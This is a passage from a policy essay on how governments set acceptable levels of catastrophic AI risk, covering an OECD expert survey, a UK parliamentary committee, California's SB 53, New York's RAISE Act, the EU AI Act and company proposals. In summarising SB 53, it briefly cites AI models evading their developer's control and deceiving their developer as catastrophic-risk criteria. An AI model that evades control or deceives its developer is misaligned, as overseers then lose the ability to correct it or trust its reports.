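The experts were less sure how to set risk thresholds. They gave only mild support to basing them on expert opinion (0.63), limits in other industries (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and none to basing them on the risks people accept in daily life (−0.02). They gave more support to a system like Britain's, with a ceiling on risk (1.25), a level below which no more safeguards are necessary (0.91), and the ALARP duty in between (0.90). But their average was zero on whether exceeding a threshold should automatically bar a model from release, which Schuett and colleagues attribute mainly to unreliable risk estimates.

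Experts in the private sector differed from the rest on some points, including whether a company should have to tell an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold. They averaged 0.5 on this question, and the others averaged 1.33.

The results are a useful record of what informed people thought, but the respondents were not a representative sample. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's own network of AI policy experts, and 61% of the participants who gave their location were in the United States, Britain or France. Fewer than 130 people answered the question about who should set thresholds. The questionnaire had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have implied that they are. It also predates the break-ins of 2026 and most company frameworks.

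The OECD ran a public consultation at about the same time, with six open questions on its website. It drew 45 people, mostly through a blog post, emails and LinkedIn. Twelve stressed the need for expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed the need to consult the public. One objected to thresholds based on probability because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

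### How much risk the public would accept

Neither the survey nor the consultation asked people how large a chance of disaster they would accept. The closest precedent is the 1978 survey of 76 civic-group members, which covered only the technologies of the time.

Asking a large sample of people one question would not settle what the limit should be. Suppose 1,000 people each state the highest yearly chance they would accept of an AI disaster that kills 1,000 or more. If 400 answer zero, 400 answer 1 in a million and 200 answer 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in a million but the average is about 200 in a million. Whoever chose between the median and the average would in effect choose the limit. Many people also have little sense of the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million.

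A better approach would be to bring together a few hundred randomly chosen citizens for several days, explain the benefits and dangers, and ask them to choose between concrete options, such as a medical advance now or the same advance a year later at a tenth of the risk. The experts in the survey gave public input a score of 0.66, the lowest for any group's input, and some doubted that the public knows enough to contribute. That doubt is reasonable when judging how a model might fail, but it matters much less when deciding what people are willing to risk.

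### The British committee's answer

On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from research institutions.

The British government is not equipped to make those decisions yet. The UK has no law on frontier AI safety. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and it tests models because companies let it. It can't require companies to show it a model before release or to report an incident, and no one has to act if it thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does.

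Along with the missing definition of acceptable risk and the lack of independent checks on safety claims, the committee's ten gaps include:

- no legal power to get access to models, and no duty to prove safety before release
- weak controls on training and internal deployment
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights
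- weak liability rules and weak protection for whistleblowers

The committee was right to put the definition first. A regulator that could halt a release but had no definition of unacceptable risk would have to invent one each time. Companies couldn't plan for its decisions, and courts would have little to review them against.

The committee also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm. British employers already have a similar duty under ALARP, and it works because courts and inspectors have a test for how far it extends. An AI duty would need its own test. It would also be harder to enforce, because most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

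The prime minister, Andy Burnham, discussed AI with the committee's chair on 30 November. In the transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), Burnham called the day "the start of a new conversation about AI" and read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies are using AI to build their next models. Byrne believes Burnham took up many of the committee's principles. But Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026), so the first gap will probably stay open for some time.

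### California's SB 53

California's law is the most developed in the United States. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies.

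SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
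- by evading the control of its developer or user

The definition gives no probability, so it doesn't settle whether a one-in-a-million chance of killing 60 people is "material". It also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If a model carried out 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold.

Under one exclusion, a company need not count information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This deals well with a problem of marginal risk, since a company can't excuse a dangerous answer by saying that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

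SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it manages risk from internal deployment. The company chooses its own thresholds, so it can comply even with very lax ones as long as it describes them and sticks to them.

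The duty to follow the framework still matters because it lets the state enforce what was a voluntary promise. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a strict framework exposes them to more violations than a vague one. That may be why Anthropic wrote a separate framework for legal compliance, which Nathan Calvin complained was weaker. SB 53 makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. xAI and Google DeepMind did not do this in a public log for their 2025 revisions.

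Every three months, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, though they can propose another reasonable schedule. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that apply to models a company never releases.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow, and stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is hurt. The only other incidents that count are a catastrophe, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of one, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that the law did not require it to report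 the incident.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A company can't punish them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly updates to the directors. These rules would have given little protection to Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining and warned the public directly, though more general California law protects other employees who report violations.

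Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. It is 0.002% for a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer to setting a limit. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling mass casualties or similar harm. "Unreasonable" isn't a number either, but a court could have decided that a company's own threshold was too lax, which SB 53 doesn't allow.

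### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same size thresholds and much the same definition of catastrophic risk (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a dedicated unit for AI enforcement (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), which makes the state more likely to find violations than if it relied on companies to report their own.

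Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. Ziosi lists it and New York's law among those inspired by SB 53.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Providers that follow the Code of Practice also write down their criteria for acceptable risk in advance and justify them.

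The European Commission can investigate a provider, require it to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began four months ago, on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| Law | Acceptable level of risk | Deadline for reporting incidents | Highest penalty |
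|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company sets its own thresholds | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company publishes its own framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, with the Code | The company sets criteria and must justify them | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

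None of these laws sets a maximum probability of harm. The EU comes closest to a public decision about acceptable risk, because the Commission can reject a company's justification and order a model off the market. If it does so several times, its decisions will gradually show where the limit is. The American states can punish a company for breaking its own rules, but can do little if those rules accept too much risk.

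One argument for starting this way is the "evidence dilemma" Ziosi describes, in which early laws may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better laws. But much of that evidence will stay inside government, because California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027, but the law covers so few companies that the state may have to leave out most of the detail to keep them anonymous.

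### The federal government's improvised limit

Congress has passed no comparable law, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the federal government's recent actions as a licensing system in practice. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not offer again until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

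The Commerce Department acted within days, which weakens the argument that governments are too slow, but the episode strengthens the worry about political motives. The government had not published a level of risk that the models exceeded, so Anthropic couldn't have known beforehand what would satisfy it, and the public can't tell whether the decision was about safety. Even if the withdrawal was justified, the public can't consent to a standard that is kept secret. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

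### What the companies propose

Two days before that withdrawal, Anthropic had asked for laws giving governments such a power. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, reports that Anthropic's proposal included fines tied to a company's global revenue. Such fines could deter a large company in a way that a $1 million penalty can't.

A more cautious draft bill, which Anthropic circulated in Congress, would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Their criticism was reasonable, because a model with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of contributing to an epidemic would be extremely dangerous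 by any of the proposed limits, yet a judge might not call the epidemic imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

In November Amodei set out five elements for a federal law: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei argues that companies can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, but legislators would still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

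David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The charge is partly plausible, because audits and embedded evaluators cost a small developer about as much as a large one, which favours companies that are already rich. A revenue threshold like California's would remove most of that advantage, but not the advantage of having helped to write the rules. An existing leader may also gain if the law slows everyone down.

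Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) accepts more of the legitimacy argument. Microsoft wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and limits on autonomous AI research that get stricter as the risk grows. It also thinks some capabilities may become "too consequential to remain subject to unilateral private decision-making or control". It wants legislators to create powers for that situation in advance, escalating from demands for information and more testing to restricted access to computing power or stronger public control.

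Microsoft also wants governments to build on emerging industry practices and to involve industry experts from the start, while keeping the final decision themselves. Using existing practices would save time, but they rarely include a stated probability of harm, so a government that copied them could end up with thorough tests and no threshold for passing them. Microsoft has a commercial interest in these proposals because it rents out computing power, and large providers would find the customer checks it recommends easier to run than small ones would.

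A legislature could start to fill this gap by setting a limit for one danger, such as biological attacks that kill 1,000 or more people. The limit would be a maximum yearly probability for all developers combined. A regulator would divide that total among the developers, choose the estimation methods and update them as the science improves. Companies would still do most of the technical work, but their estimated risk would have to stay within a limit that voters could debate and change.
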